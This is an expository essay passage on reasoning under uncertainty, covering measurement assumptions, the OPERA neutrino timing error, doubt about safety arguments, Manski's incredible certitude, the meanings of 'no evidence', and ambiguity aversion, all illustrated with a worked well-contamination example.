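But the household has seen only that a paper strip didn't change colour. To conclude that the well is probably safe, it must assume that the strip works, that the cupful it tested is like the rest of the water, and that the strip reacts to whatever would make people ill. These are *background assumptions*, claims that must hold for an observation to support a conclusion.

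The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that a physicist who tests a hypothesis always relies on theories about the instruments too. If the result contradicts the prediction, the hypothesis or at least one of those theories is false, but logic alone can't show which. The physicist has to judge which is most likely to be wrong.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, Eran Tal separates an instrument's reading from the outcome of the measurement. A reading is a state of the instrument, such as the digits on a display. An outcome is a claim about the object, such as that it weighs 20 grams, give or take 1 gram, with a probability of 68%. Inferring the outcome from the reading requires a model of how the instrument, the object and their surroundings affect each other. For example, a 10-metre steel tape is about 2 mm longer at 40°C than at 20°C, so the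 same mark stands for slightly different lengths at different temperatures. The philosophy blog Elucidations gives the example of satellite navigation, which would soon send drivers the wrong way if engineers didn't correct the satellites' clocks for the effects of relativity.

### Calibration, reliability and validity

To *calibrate* an instrument is to establish how its readings correspond to the quantity it measures. *Calibration* (Tal, 2017) treats this as modelling the whole measurement process. A bathroom scale that always shows 2 kg too much is badly calibrated, but anyone who knows about the error can subtract it.

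*Reliability* is how well repeated measurements of the same thing agree. A scale that shows 68, 74 and 71 kg within a minute is unreliable. Averaging reduces random errors. If they have a standard deviation of 3 kg, the average of 100 readings has a standard deviation of 0.3 kg. But if a scale is badly calibrated and reads 2 kg too high, the average will also be 2 kg too high, so readings can agree closely and still be wrong.

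An instrument has *validity* for some purpose if it measures what its user wants to know. An accurate bathroom scale is a poor measure of body fat, because muscle also has weight. Validity is hardest to establish in psychology. Tal describes questionnaires that test how well people understand English. The answers may be repeatable and closely fit a statistical model even if the questionnaire partly measures practice at taking tests. Psychologists therefore check whether different tests of the same ability give similar results, though two tests could agree because they share a flaw. For a similar reason, medical panels that use the GRADE system lower their rating of evidence when a trial measured something other than what matters to patients.

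A test strip that accurately and reliably detects nitrate from fertiliser may still be no guide to whether a well contains bacteria from a leaking septic tank, and using more strips wouldn't help. Even a faultless instrument can give a misleading result if the sample is unrepresentative, as when someone tests the well water in a dry August but rain washes manure into the well every winter.

### A strip that may be dead

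Suppose the packet of strips spent the summer in a hot shed, and the heat may have destroyed the chemical in all of them. A strip without the working chemical never changes colour, so it always reads "clean". Let q be the chance, before the household uses a strip, that the heat destroyed the chemical in the whole packet.

A contaminated well can now produce a "clean" reading in two ways. Either the strip is dead, or it works and misses the contamination. The probabilities are:

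P(contaminated and reads "clean") = q × 0.10 + (1 − q) × 0.005 = 0.005 + 0.095q

P(reads "clean") = q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.815 = 0.815 + 0.185q

Dividing the first by the second gives the chance of contamination after a "clean" reading:

P(contaminated, given "clean") = (0.005 + 0.095q) / (0.815 + 0.185q)

| Chance that the packet is dead (q) | Chance of contamination after "clean" | Better option |
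|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006 | Drink unboiled |
| 0.05 | 0.012 | Drink unboiled |
| 0.12 | 0.020 | About equal |
| 0.20 | 0.028 | Boil |
| 1 | 0.10 | Boil |

If the household is 95% sure that its test strips work, it can stop boiling its water. If it is only 80% sure, it should keep boiling it, even though the well is about 97% likely to be clean in that case.

The same doubt doesn't affect a "contaminated" reading. A dead strip never gives that reading, so the strip must be working, and the chance of contamination is about 51% whatever the value of q.

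Damp might cause the opposite fault and make every strip read "contaminated". A "contaminated" reading would then be weaker evidence, but at worst it would be no evidence and leave the household's credence at its initial 0.10, still five times the threshold for boiling. The household should therefore boil the water however likely this fault is. It would need to investigate the fault only if it hoped to save fuel by finding a better test.

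An assumption matters to a decision only if its failure could change the choice, which depends on the stakes as well as the instrument. If boiling were troublesome enough to raise the threshold to 0.20, the household could ignore whether the hot shed had ruined the packet. Even a packet that was certainly dead would leave its credence at 0.10, still below the threshold, so it should drink the water unboiled.

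With the original losses and q at 0.20, the household benefits from checking the packet, which it can do by dipping a second strip in ditch water that it knows is foul. If the strip changes colour, the packet isn't dead, and the chance that the well is contaminated returns to 0.006. The household can then drink the water unboiled, with an expected loss of 0.307. If the strip doesn't change colour, the household boils the water, with a loss of 1. After the first "clean" reading, the chance of a colour change is 73%, so checking reduces the expected loss by about half a unit, from 1 for boiling without checking to about 0.50.

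Testing the well again with strips from the same packet is much less useful. A second "clean" reading lowers the chance of contamination only from 0.028 to 0.026, so the household should still boil its water. Ten "clean" readings in a row raise the chance to 0.044, because such a run is a sign that the packet is dead. Working strips give a false alarm one time in ten. If those false alarms are independent, ten working strips would all read "clean" on a clean well only about 35% of the time, while ten dead strips always would, whether or not the well is contaminated.

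### The neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

The OPERA experiment, in an underground laboratory at Gran Sasso in Italy, detected neutrinos (nearly weightless particles) sent from CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, 730 km away. In September 2011, CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* announced that more than 15,000 neutrinos seemed to have travelled about 20 parts per million faster than light, arriving roughly 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have. The physicists had measured the distance to within 20 cm and the flight time to within 10 nanoseconds, so random error was a poor explanation.

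Many physicists still didn't believe it. Science News' *Loose cable blamed for speedy neutrinos* quotes a Nobel laureate who said it had always been clear that the result "could not have been true". They had grounds for doubt. Relativity had passed a great many tests, and neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 had matched the speed of light to within two parts in a billion, although their energies were far lower than those of OPERA's neutrinos. Suppose that before the announcement a physicist put the chance that neutrinos can travel faster than light in this way at one in a million, and the chance of a hidden fault that would produce this result at one in a thousand. Afterward, the physicist should think a fault about a thousand times as likely as a discovery. These invented figures show how someone can accept that the team was careful and still reject its result.

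OPERA repeated the measurement that autumn with much shorter pulses from CERN, and about 20 neutrinos again appeared to arrive early. This ruled out an error in the timing of the pulses as they left. But both tests used the same clock and cables at Gran Sasso, so an error in that equipment could have affected both results.

The fault was in the path of the time signal, which an 8.3 km optical fibre carried from a GPS receiver on the surface to the experiment's master clock. The physicists had measured the fibre's delay in 2006 and 2007, and their analysis assumed that it had stayed the same. The corrected version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reports that when they measured it again in December 2011, it was 73 nanoseconds longer. A poorly connected cable had reduced the light reaching the converter at the end, so the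 converter responded late and the neutrinos seemed early. The team also found an oscillator that ran slightly fast, which had partly hidden the first fault by making the neutrinos seem late. After both corrections, the neutrinos were 6.5 nanoseconds early, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 and a systematic one of about 8, which is consistent with the speed of light.

A separate check showed when the fault began. Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012), in *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, used 306 muons (particles produced by cosmic rays) that had passed through both OPERA and another detector about 160 metres away. The difference between the two detectors' clocks shifted by 73 ± 9 nanoseconds in August 2008 and shifted back in December 2011. All the neutrino data came from between those dates. ICARUS, another experiment at Gran Sasso, timed seven neutrinos with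 its own equipment and found that they travelled at the speed of light. Those seven were better evidence against the anomaly than thousands more from OPERA would have been, because they didn't depend on OPERA's cable.

Measuring the fibre again before the announcement would probably have prevented the affair, though that check is more obvious now than it was then, when it was one of hundreds the team could have made. Announcing the result was still defensible, because the physicists had spent months looking for a fault and asked others to look too. Even someone who thought the result was almost certainly wrong could agree that announcing it this way was right.

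### When the argument itself may be wrong

An argument can have a hidden fault just as an instrument can. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what to think when a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They point out that this is only the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, the overall probability is:

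P(X) = P(X, given A) × P(A) + P(X, given not A) × P(not A)

The household with the doubtful strips can use the same formula. At q = 0.20, a strip that reads "clean" is 76.5% likely to be working, so the chance of contamination is 0.0061 × 0.765 + 0.10 × 0.235, which is 0.028, as before.

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The report looks solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is still only one in a thousand. The chance that the report is flawed and a catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. Almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. This hardly matters for ordinary risks, because the same correction would change a 10% risk to about 10.0001%.

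One in a thousand may be too generous to the report. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers never reach the point of retraction. They divide the possible errors into three kinds:

- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was between 20 and 40 million years old. Nobody then knew about radioactivity, which produces more heat.
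- **Model.** The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the relevant physics but had left out the reactions of one form of lithium.
- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Their main case is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth, for example by producing "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert everything it touched into more of itself. Physicists assessing an American collider, the RHIC, put this risk at less than two in a billion for each year of operation. The physicists' argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%.

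The assessment treated the survival of the Earth and stars under constant bombardment by cosmic rays as evidence that such collisions are safe. But nobody could be alive to observe a destroyed Earth, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out this flaw when the collider had been running for five years. They estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion a year, which was even lower than the original estimate. A flaw in a safety argument therefore doesn't necessarily mean there is any danger.

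Ord and colleagues then considered CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where the main fear was black holes. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the chance of disaster would have to be below about one in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought this too bold to assume without further argument.

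It is also hard to see why the chance should be as high as 0.15%. Someone who thinks a failed safety argument would leave a one in a million chance of disaster gets an overall risk of one in 10 billion, or 0.65 expected deaths. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea how likely disaster would be if the argument failed. Their formula shows that the safety case needed to address this question, but it doesn't show that the collider was too dangerous to use. The formula is a stronger objection to extremely small estimates. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of the physicists behind CERN's analysis spoke of a probability below one in 10⁴⁰, but no chain of human reasoning is reliable enough to justify that as an overall credence.

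Scott Alexander made a similar point in 2010, in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. He imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, which is the confidence inside the argument. The confidence outside it should be much lower, because political scientists misunderstand elections and programmers make mistakes far more often than one time in a billion. If there is a 1% chance that the model is worthless, and the race would then be 50-50, the incumbent has a 0.5% chance of losing, five million times the one-in-a-billion chance the model gives.

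Alexander argues that a flawed model should move people back towards what they thought before they saw it, which in this case was 50%, even though a flaw might seem as likely to make the model's estimate too low as too high. By the same reasoning, someone with one ticket in a lottery of a billion doesn't need to correct their odds for the possibility that the lottery is rigged. Their chance is still one in a billion, since there is no more reason to think it is rigged in their favour than in anyone else's.

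*Advancing Certainty*, a reply to this sort of caution, defends very high confidence. It mocks the idea that nobody should be 99.9999% sure of anything because nobody could make a million such statements with only one mistake. Someone making one every ten seconds would need months and would make mistakes from exhaustion. This is a fair objection to the thought experiment, since being tired after 900,000 statements has no bearing on one careful judgement. It is a weaker objection to Alexander's argument, which depends on how often careful people make undetected mistakes in single arguments.

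### Incredible certitude

Analysts can also make their conclusions look firmer by making stronger assumptions. The economist Charles Manski, writing about policy analysis, calls the result "incredible certitude", or certainty that isn't credible. He proposes a "law of decreasing credibility", under which conclusions become less believable as the assumptions behind them get stronger. When the data are fixed, an analyst who wants a more precise conclusion must therefore often accept a less believable one.

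Suppose a council wants to know how many of a valley's 100 wells are contaminated. The owners of 80 wells allow testing, which finds contamination in eight. The owners of the other 20 refuse.

| Assumption about the 20 untested wells | Share of all 100 wells contaminated |
|---|---|
| None | 8% to 28% |
| Contaminated at most twice as often as the tested wells | 8% to 12% |
| Contaminated exactly as often as the tested wells | 10% |

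Each row uses the same data. The 10% figure is the most precise, but it depends on the assumption that owners refused for reasons unrelated to the state of their wells. Some may have refused because they feared what a test would find.

A household in the valley doesn't need that assumption. Its threshold is 2%, so it should boil its water wherever the figure falls between 8% and 28%. If boiling were more trouble and the threshold were 20%, the full range would leave the choice open. The assumption in the second row would then be enough to decide against boiling, without the stronger one in the third row. An analyst who reports all three rows lets people see which assumption their decision depends on.

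*Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* names several forms of unwarranted certainty. "Dueling certitudes" occur when rival experts confidently report contradictory figures because they started from different assumptions. An example of "wishful extrapolation" is assuming, without good reason, that a programme that worked in one city will work as well in another. "Conventional certitudes" are figures that people accept by convention even though the assumptions behind them are doubtful.

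In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2018), Manski considers why researchers report a single number without showing how much it would change under other assumptions. Economists often say that incentives tempt them to do so. Manski concludes that the practice has some appeal in a few limited contexts at most. An official may have to put a single number in a budget, but researchers can state the assumptions behind that number, and the official's need for it doesn't justify hiding how sensitive it is to them.

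### Two meanings of "no evidence"

"There is no evidence that the well is contaminated" could mean that someone has tested the water properly and found nothing, or that nobody has tested it. A "clean" reading from a working strip lowers the chance of contamination from 0.10 to 0.006, while a "clean" reading from a dead strip leaves it at 0.10, as if nobody had tested the water. With either strip, the household can truthfully say that it has found no evidence of contamination.

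Failing to find something is evidence that it is absent only if the search was more likely to find nothing when the thing was absent than when it was present. If a working test strip reads "clean" for 90% of safe wells and 5% of contaminated ones, a "clean" reading is strong evidence that the water is safe. A dead strip reads "clean" for every well, so its reading isn't evidence either way.

The size of a search matters too. According to *Missing data as data*, if something never occurs in n observations, the 95% confidence interval for how often it occurs runs from 0 to about 3/n. If a council tests 30 randomly chosen wells and finds no contamination, the upper limit for the true rate is about 10%. If it tests 300 and finds none, the upper limit is about 1%, half the household's threshold.

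Doctors often blur the two meanings of "no evidence". In a 2013 essay, the physician Scott Braithwaite asked his colleagues to stop saying "there is no evidence to suggest". *Six dangerous words* (2013) recounts his observation that there is no evidence to suggest that looking both ways before crossing a street saves lives, if "evidence" has to mean a formal test in a large enough study. BMJ's *Beware evidence-based evangelists* (2013) lists his alternatives. A doctor could say that the evidence is inconclusive, that it is inconclusive but there are other reasons to expect a benefit, that studies have shown there is no benefit, or that the choice is close and depends on the patient.

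*"No evidence" as a Valley of Bad Rationality* retells the story of a cancer patient who had done well on chemotherapy. A relative asked whether more treatment might kill any remaining cancer, and the doctor said there was no evidence that it would help. The relative asked whether many studies had found no benefit or whether there were too few studies to tell. The doctor didn't understand the difference, but the patient needed to know which was true. If good studies had found no benefit, the side effects would be reason enough to stop. If nobody had studied the question, the patient would have to weigh the side effects against a rough estimate of the chance that more treatment would help.

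Researchers sometimes treat a result that isn't statistically significant as proof of no effect, when it may only mean that the study was too small to detect one. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* examined 63 statements about such results in article abstracts and found that 18, or 29%, claimed outright that there was no effect.

Public statements can have the same ambiguity. In April 2020, when governments were considering "immunity passports" for people who had recovered from COVID-19, the World Health Organization said there was no evidence that people who had recovered and had antibodies were protected from a second infection. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* points out that readers could take this to mean either that scientists had looked for immunity and failed to find it or that they hadn't looked yet. The ambiguity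 let the organization sound pessimistic without making a prediction.

In *The Phrase "No Evidence" Is A Red Flag For Bad Science Communication*, Alexander complains that journalists say "no evidence" both about plausible claims that nobody has checked and about claims that scientists have disproved. Readers who see several "no evidence" claims turn out to be true may stop believing the phrase when journalists apply it to a baseless rumour about vaccines. He also points out that nobody has published a study showing that Henry VIII had a spleen, but people are right to be sure that he did because they know about human bodies in general.

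The day after that post, the Financial Times ran a "no evidence" headline about whether a new coronavirus variant was less lethal, referring to one study that had failed to find a difference. In *Addendum To "No Evidence" Post*, Alexander compares the headline with a forecasting site, where the estimated chance that the variant was less lethal fell from 72% to 63% after the study and later rose to 80%. The forecasters might have been wrong, but they treated the study as one piece of evidence among several. Someone deciding whether to cancel a trip could have used their 63% estimate, but the headline gave no probability.

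### Whether the doubting ever ends

If every measurement depends on assumptions, checking one assumption requires others. The household can test its packet of strips on ditch water it believes is foul, but it might be wrong about the water. It could send the water to a laboratory, but the laboratory might mislabel the bottle. It may seem that the household could never be justified in stopping its checks.

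The household can make a decision, however, without removing every doubt. It can stop checking when the remaining doubts are too small to change the choice, or when checking them would be more trouble than it is worth. A 1% chance that the strips are dead raises the chance of contamination after a "clean" reading only from 0.006 to 0.007, so the household can drink the water without proving that the strips work. Some checks also depend on fewer assumptions than they seem to. If the strip in the ditch water changes colour, the packet isn't dead, whether or not the ditch was foul.

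A mercury thermometer works only because mercury expands when heated, so using one to test whether things expand when heated looks circular. But physicists can first compare it with a gas thermometer, which depends on a different principle. The philosopher Hasok Chang has described how people first judged heat by crude methods, used those judgements to build instruments, and then used the instruments to correct the judgements. They never had a starting point that was beyond doubt, but each round of corrections made the instruments and theories fit together better.

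Independent arguments reduce doubt in a similar way. CERN's analysis of black holes gave three. The first was that any black holes the collider made would evaporate at once. The second was that if they didn't, they would keep an electric charge, so similar black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and already done any damage they could. The third was that, if the second argument also failed, black holes able to destroy the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. According to the analysis, a disaster is possible only if all three arguments fail. This is much less likely than any one of them failing, unless they share a mistake, as ten strips from one packet might.

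Ord and colleagues also apply their argument to itself. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should accept the safety report's figure of one in a billion, and a 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million. Even allowing for that doubt, the average is about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's estimate. They also consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't end the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to cause a disaster, so dropping it seems no more dangerous than not dropping it, and the two tiny risks balance out.

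Checking known assumptions doesn't reveal errors that nobody has thought of. Kelvin could have checked every assumption he knew he was making and still not have discovered radioactivity. People can at best make a crude allowance for such errors, based on how often similar arguments have failed, and that allowance will be open to dispute. But as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues in a discussion of public risks, people have to work with rough probabilities whenever they can't avoid a choice and doing nothing is just one of the options.

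## Should the amount of evidence affect the choice?

Two households may both have a credence of 0.10, one based on tests of hundreds of wells in the valley and the other on a neighbour's guess. If they also have the same values, the same choice maximizes expected utility for both. Decision theorists disagree about whether they should ever choose differently because one has more evidence.

### Peirce and Keynes on weight

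The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote in 1878 that to describe a belief properly, "not one number but two are requisite", one for the probability and one for the amount of knowledge behind it. *Decision under Uncertainty* (Hill, 2018) traces the idea from Peirce to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who in 1921 called the amount of relevant evidence its *weight*.

New evidence can raise a credence, lower it or leave it unchanged, but on Keynes's account it always adds weight. Someone who tests 10 wells and finds one contaminated might put the rate at about 10%. If they test 1,000 more and find 100 contaminated, their estimate will hardly change, but it will have far more weight.

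Keynes called the question of how the weight of evidence should affect decisions "highly perplexing" (quoted in Hill, 2019, *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting*). He thought it natural that weight should have some influence, but he knew of no principle for calculating how much.

### Two urns

Hill illustrates the problem with two urns that contain only black and white balls. Someone has drawn a ball from one urn a million times, putting it back each time, and half the draws were black. Nobody has ever drawn from the other. A person with no reason to favour either colour will probably have a credence of 1/2 in drawing a black ball from either urn.

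Suppose a bet pays 100 units if the next ball is black and nothing if it is white. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 100 = 50 for either urn, so someone who maximises expected utility will be indifferent between them. The million draws from one urn affect the calculation only by supporting a credence of 1/2 in black, and the credence for the unsampled urn is also 1/2.

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described choices like this and reported that many people prefer to bet on the urn they know more about, whichever colour wins. Economists call this *ambiguity aversion*, and later experiments have found it too. No set of credences can justify it under expected utility. Someone who prefers the sampled urn for a bet on black must think black is less than 50% likely in the unsampled urn. If they also prefer the sampled urn for a bet on white, they must think white is less than 50% likely in the unsampled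 urn, but the two probabilities have to add up to 1.

These preferences also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, as the common choices in Allais's case do. The table shows what each bet pays when someone draws one ball from each urn.

| Bet | Both black | Sampled black, unsampled white | Sampled white, unsampled black | Both white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, sampled urn | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
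| Black, unsampled urn | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| White, sampled urn | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| White, unsampled urn | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The two bets on black differ only in the middle columns, and so do the two bets on white. In those columns, a bet on black from the sampled urn pays the same as a bet on white from the unsampled urn. Anyone who prefers the sampled urn when betting on black should therefore prefer the unsampled urn when betting on white, but the people Ellsberg described choose the sampled urn both times.

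### The Bayesian reply

In this debate, a *Bayesian* is someone who thinks that a rational person has a single credence in each claim, revises it by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility. Bayesians can accept that weight exists and say that it shows in how far new evidence would move a credence. In 1977, Skyrms called a credence *resilient* if new evidence would move it very little.

Suppose that before anyone sampled the urns, a person thought every proportion of black balls equally likely. If the next ball from the unsampled urn is black, their credence that the following ball will be black should rise from 1/2 to 2/3. If the next ball from the sampled urn is black, it should rise only to about 0.5000005.

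This difference matters to someone who can see one draw from an urn before choosing which colour to bet on. With the unsampled urn, they should bet on the colour they saw, which raises the expected value of the bet from 50 to about 66.7. With the sampled urn, seeing a draw raises the expected value by only 0.00005.

The same is true of the wells. Suppose the household that relied on a guess thinks the rate of contamination in the valley is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, which averages 10%. If it could learn the true rate, it would drink the water unboiled at 1%, for an expected loss of 0.5, and boil it at 19%, for a loss of 1. Its average loss would be 0.75, compared with 1 if it boiled the water without learning the rate, so the information is worth 0.25 units. The information is worth nothing to the household that already knows the rate is 10%. But if neither household can learn more before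 choosing, both should boil the water.

On this view, the weight of evidence affects whether to gather more. By Good's theorem, a Bayesian never expects to lose by gathering free evidence. Once someone has to choose, weight has no role, because the unsampled urn is as likely to have more black balls than the sampled one as fewer.

The economist Howard Raiffa pointed out that people who can choose the colour can remove the ambiguity by tossing a fair coin and betting on black if it lands heads and white if it lands tails. If a proportion b of the balls are black, the chance of winning is 0.5 × b + 0.5 × (1 − b), which is 0.5 whatever b is. The coin toss also protects them against someone who has filled the urn to make them lose. It doesn't help when someone else fixes the colour, or when the decision is about a well.

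Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that economists who accept Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most of them would call absurd, such as refusing free information or letting unrecoverable losses affect a decision. They think people make Ellsberg's choices by misapplying a sensible habit. Outside the laboratory, someone who offers a bet on an unknown urn may well know what is in it, so wariness is wise.

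Their explanation is plausible for urns but less convincing for decisions in which nobody is betting against the person choosing. Hill compares our world with an imaginary one in which the climate isn't changing. Weather records give precise probabilities of floods and droughts in the imaginary world but not in ours, where a planner might still arrive at the same figures as a best guess. A Bayesian planner would then build the same flood defences in both worlds, and no opponent has set the odds in either.

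In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein also concede to their critics that Bayesian methods don't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. The case for giving black a credence of 1/2 in the unsampled urn is that nothing distinguishes the colours. No similar argument supports a figure of 0.10 for a well, or any particular figure for rainfall in fifty years' time. A Bayesian can use such a figure to calculate what to do but can't always justify it.

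### Hill's alternative

Some theorists respond by representing a person's beliefs with a set of probabilities instead of a single one, an approach known as *imprecise probabilities*. The person holds a judgement, such as "black is at least 25% likely", only if it is true for every probability in the set. If the probabilities for black in the unsampled urn range from 1/4 to 3/4, the person holds that judgement but has no view on whether black is more likely than white.

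Hill thinks one committee isn't enough, because it either makes a judgement or doesn't, with no degrees of confidence. Many people would give black a credence of 1/2 for both urns but be surer of that credence for one of them. He therefore uses a series of nested sets, which he calls a *confidence ranking*. He compares it to a scientific community, with a few leading scientists at the centre, then all the full professors, then all active researchers, and finally everyone in the field. The community holds a judgement with low confidence if only the leading scientists agree on it, and with high confidence if everyone does. Larger groups agree on less, so the judgements people hold with high confidence are usually vaguer.

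He links this ranking to decisions through the maxim that the higher the stakes, the more confidence a belief needs before it can play a role in the decision. A *cautiousness coefficient*, which is a function rather than a single number, applies the maxim by assigning one of the sets to each decision, with larger sets for higher stakes. Someone might use the smallest set to decide where to eat and a very large one to decide where to build a dam.

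The person then needs a rule for choosing with a set of probabilities. Under the *maximin* rule, they calculate each option's expected utility for every probability in the set and choose the option whose lowest result is highest. Under the *unanimity* rule, they prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected utility for every probability in the set.

In Hill's example, a person who faces high stakes is still confident that black is 50% likely in the sampled urn. For the unsampled urn, they are confident only that the probability is between 1/4 and 3/4. With the maximin rule, the bets on black have these values:

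| Stakes | Probability for sampled urn | Probability for unsampled urn | Value, sampled | Value, unsampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1/2 | 1/2 | Half the prize | Half the prize |
| High | 1/2 | 1/4 to 3/4 | Half the prize | A quarter of the prize |

A bet on white from the unsampled urn is also worth only a quarter of the prize at high stakes, because white is 25% likely if black is 75% likely. The person therefore prefers the sampled urn for both colours, as in Ellsberg's example. The unanimity rule, by contrast, doesn't rank the urns, because the sampled urn is better at a probability of 1/4 and the unsampled urn is better at 3/4. The person must then choose on some other basis, such as keeping what they already have, putting off the decision or picking at random.

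A standard argument for assigning each event a single probability is that people who don't will accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Hill replies that the argument assumes that people have, for each bet, one price at which they would either buy or sell it, and that this price is the same fraction of the prize at any stakes. He imagines an urn of 100 balls, of which at least 10 are black and at least 20 are white. For a bet that pays $1 million on black, someone might pay no more than $100,000 as a buyer and accept no less than $800,000 as a seller. If the prize were only $1, they might pay much more than 10 cents. These prices don't expose them to a guaranteed loss.

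In the well example, the model and expected utility often lead to the same choice. If the household that relied on a guess uses a range of 0.03 to 0.30, the whole range is above its action threshold of 0.02, so it should boil the water under either rule. The amount of evidence can change the choice only when the range includes the threshold.

Suppose instead that two households put the chance of contamination at 0.01, one based on thousands of tests and the other on a guess. At that figure, drinking the water unboiled is better than boiling it by half a unit. But if the second household considers the stakes high enough to use a range of 0.002 to 0.05, its expected loss from drinking it unboiled could be as high as 2.5, compared with 1 for boiling. Under maximin, that household should boil its water, while the first should drink it unboiled.

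A Bayesian would object that the second household gives up half a unit on average by boiling, because its 0.01 already allows for the possibility that the rate is 5%. The objection is right if the household reached 0.01 by averaging the possible rates, weighted by how likely it judged each to be. Boiling would then count the worst possibilities twice. But if the household chose 0.01 only because someone asked for a number, it didn't average anything, and the objection is much weaker.

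### Inconsistency over time

Critics of these models object that people who follow them will make plans and then abandon them for no good reason. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone who uses the maximin rule and considers every mixture possible must choose between two bets, each with a prize of 100.

- **Black or yellow.** Exactly 60 of the 90 balls win, so this bet is worth 66.7.
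- **Red or yellow.** There may be no yellow balls, so at worst only 30 of the 90 win, and this bet is worth 33.3.

They choose "black or yellow". Someone then draws a ball and announces that it isn't yellow. There may be no black balls, so the bet they hold is now worth nothing to them. The other bet is worth at least 33.3, since red makes up at least a third of the balls that aren't yellow. They therefore want to swap, even though the announcement ruled out only a case in which both bets would have won.

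If they know in advance that they will swap, they should expect the announcement to leave them with "red or yellow", which is worth 33.3 units less to them. They would therefore give up to 33.3 units to avoid hearing it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider this aversion to free information absurd.

Under Hill's model, this problem arises only if the stakes require a wide range of probabilities. The unanimity rule avoids the swap because it ranks neither bet above the other before or after the announcement, but this means it gives the person no guidance at either point.

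One response is *consistent planning*, which Siniscalchi (2011) analyses in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*. People who plan consistently predict what they will want later and choose the best plan they will actually carry out. This prevents surprises, but the person with the urn would still want to avoid the announcement.

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that consistency should be tested against the possibilities a person actually foresees and plans for, rather than the usual test against those a theorist has chosen. In an earlier version, *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity* (2013), he argues that information then never has negative value unless it interferes with other information the person was expecting. This approach may remove the formal conflict, but it makes consistency depend on what someone foresaw, which is hard for anyone else to check. He also argues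 that having an account of severe uncertainty justifies accepting some awkwardness about plans, but a Bayesian can reasonably judge that awkwardness to be worse than lacking such an account.

People do behave in the way the critics describe. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) asked participants to choose between bets on a three-colour urn before and after receiving a signal. Most people who weren't averse to ambiguity kept to their plans and considered only the outcomes that were still possible. Most of those who were averse failed to do at least one of these, more often by abandoning their plans. These results don't show which group chose rationally.

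### Excess caution

Used alone, the maximin rule can be extremely cautious. Someone who follows it and thinks the unsampled urn could contain any mixture values a bet on black at nothing, since there may be no black balls. They would rather bet on black from an urn they know contains one black ball and 99 white ones, whether the prize was $1 or $1 billion.

Hill's maxim deals with the $1 bet, because it lets a person use a single probability when little is at stake. But it still allows someone to prefer the urn with one black ball when the prize is $1 billion, and bad advice does the most damage when the stakes are high.

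Other rules are less severe. The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested valuing an option at a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected utilities. If the probability of black is between 1/4 and 3/4 and the worst case gets 70% of the weight, a bet on black with a prize of 100 is worth 0.7 × 25 + 0.3 × 75 = 40. In the *smooth ambiguity* model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji published in 2005, people judge how likely each probability is, and an option is worth less if its expected utility varies between those probabilities. For example, if 1/4 and 3/4 are equally likely, a person could average the square roots of 25 and 75 and then square the result, giving the bet a value of about 47.

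Hill objects that if people can say how likely each probability is, they might as well average the probabilities and use expected utility. Otherwise they may treat a 20% chance of getting a 50% chance of a prize differently from a 10% chance of the prize, which looks like a mistake, since 20% of 50% is 10%.

Ellsberg's choices may not show a general dislike of thin evidence. If the urns contain balls of ten colours instead of two, people tend to prefer betting on the unknown urn, according to Hill's survey. They seem to dislike ambiguity when they have an even chance of winning and to like it when their chances are poor. This pattern doesn't fit a rule of always assuming the worst, and it gives some support to the view that the original choices came from habit.

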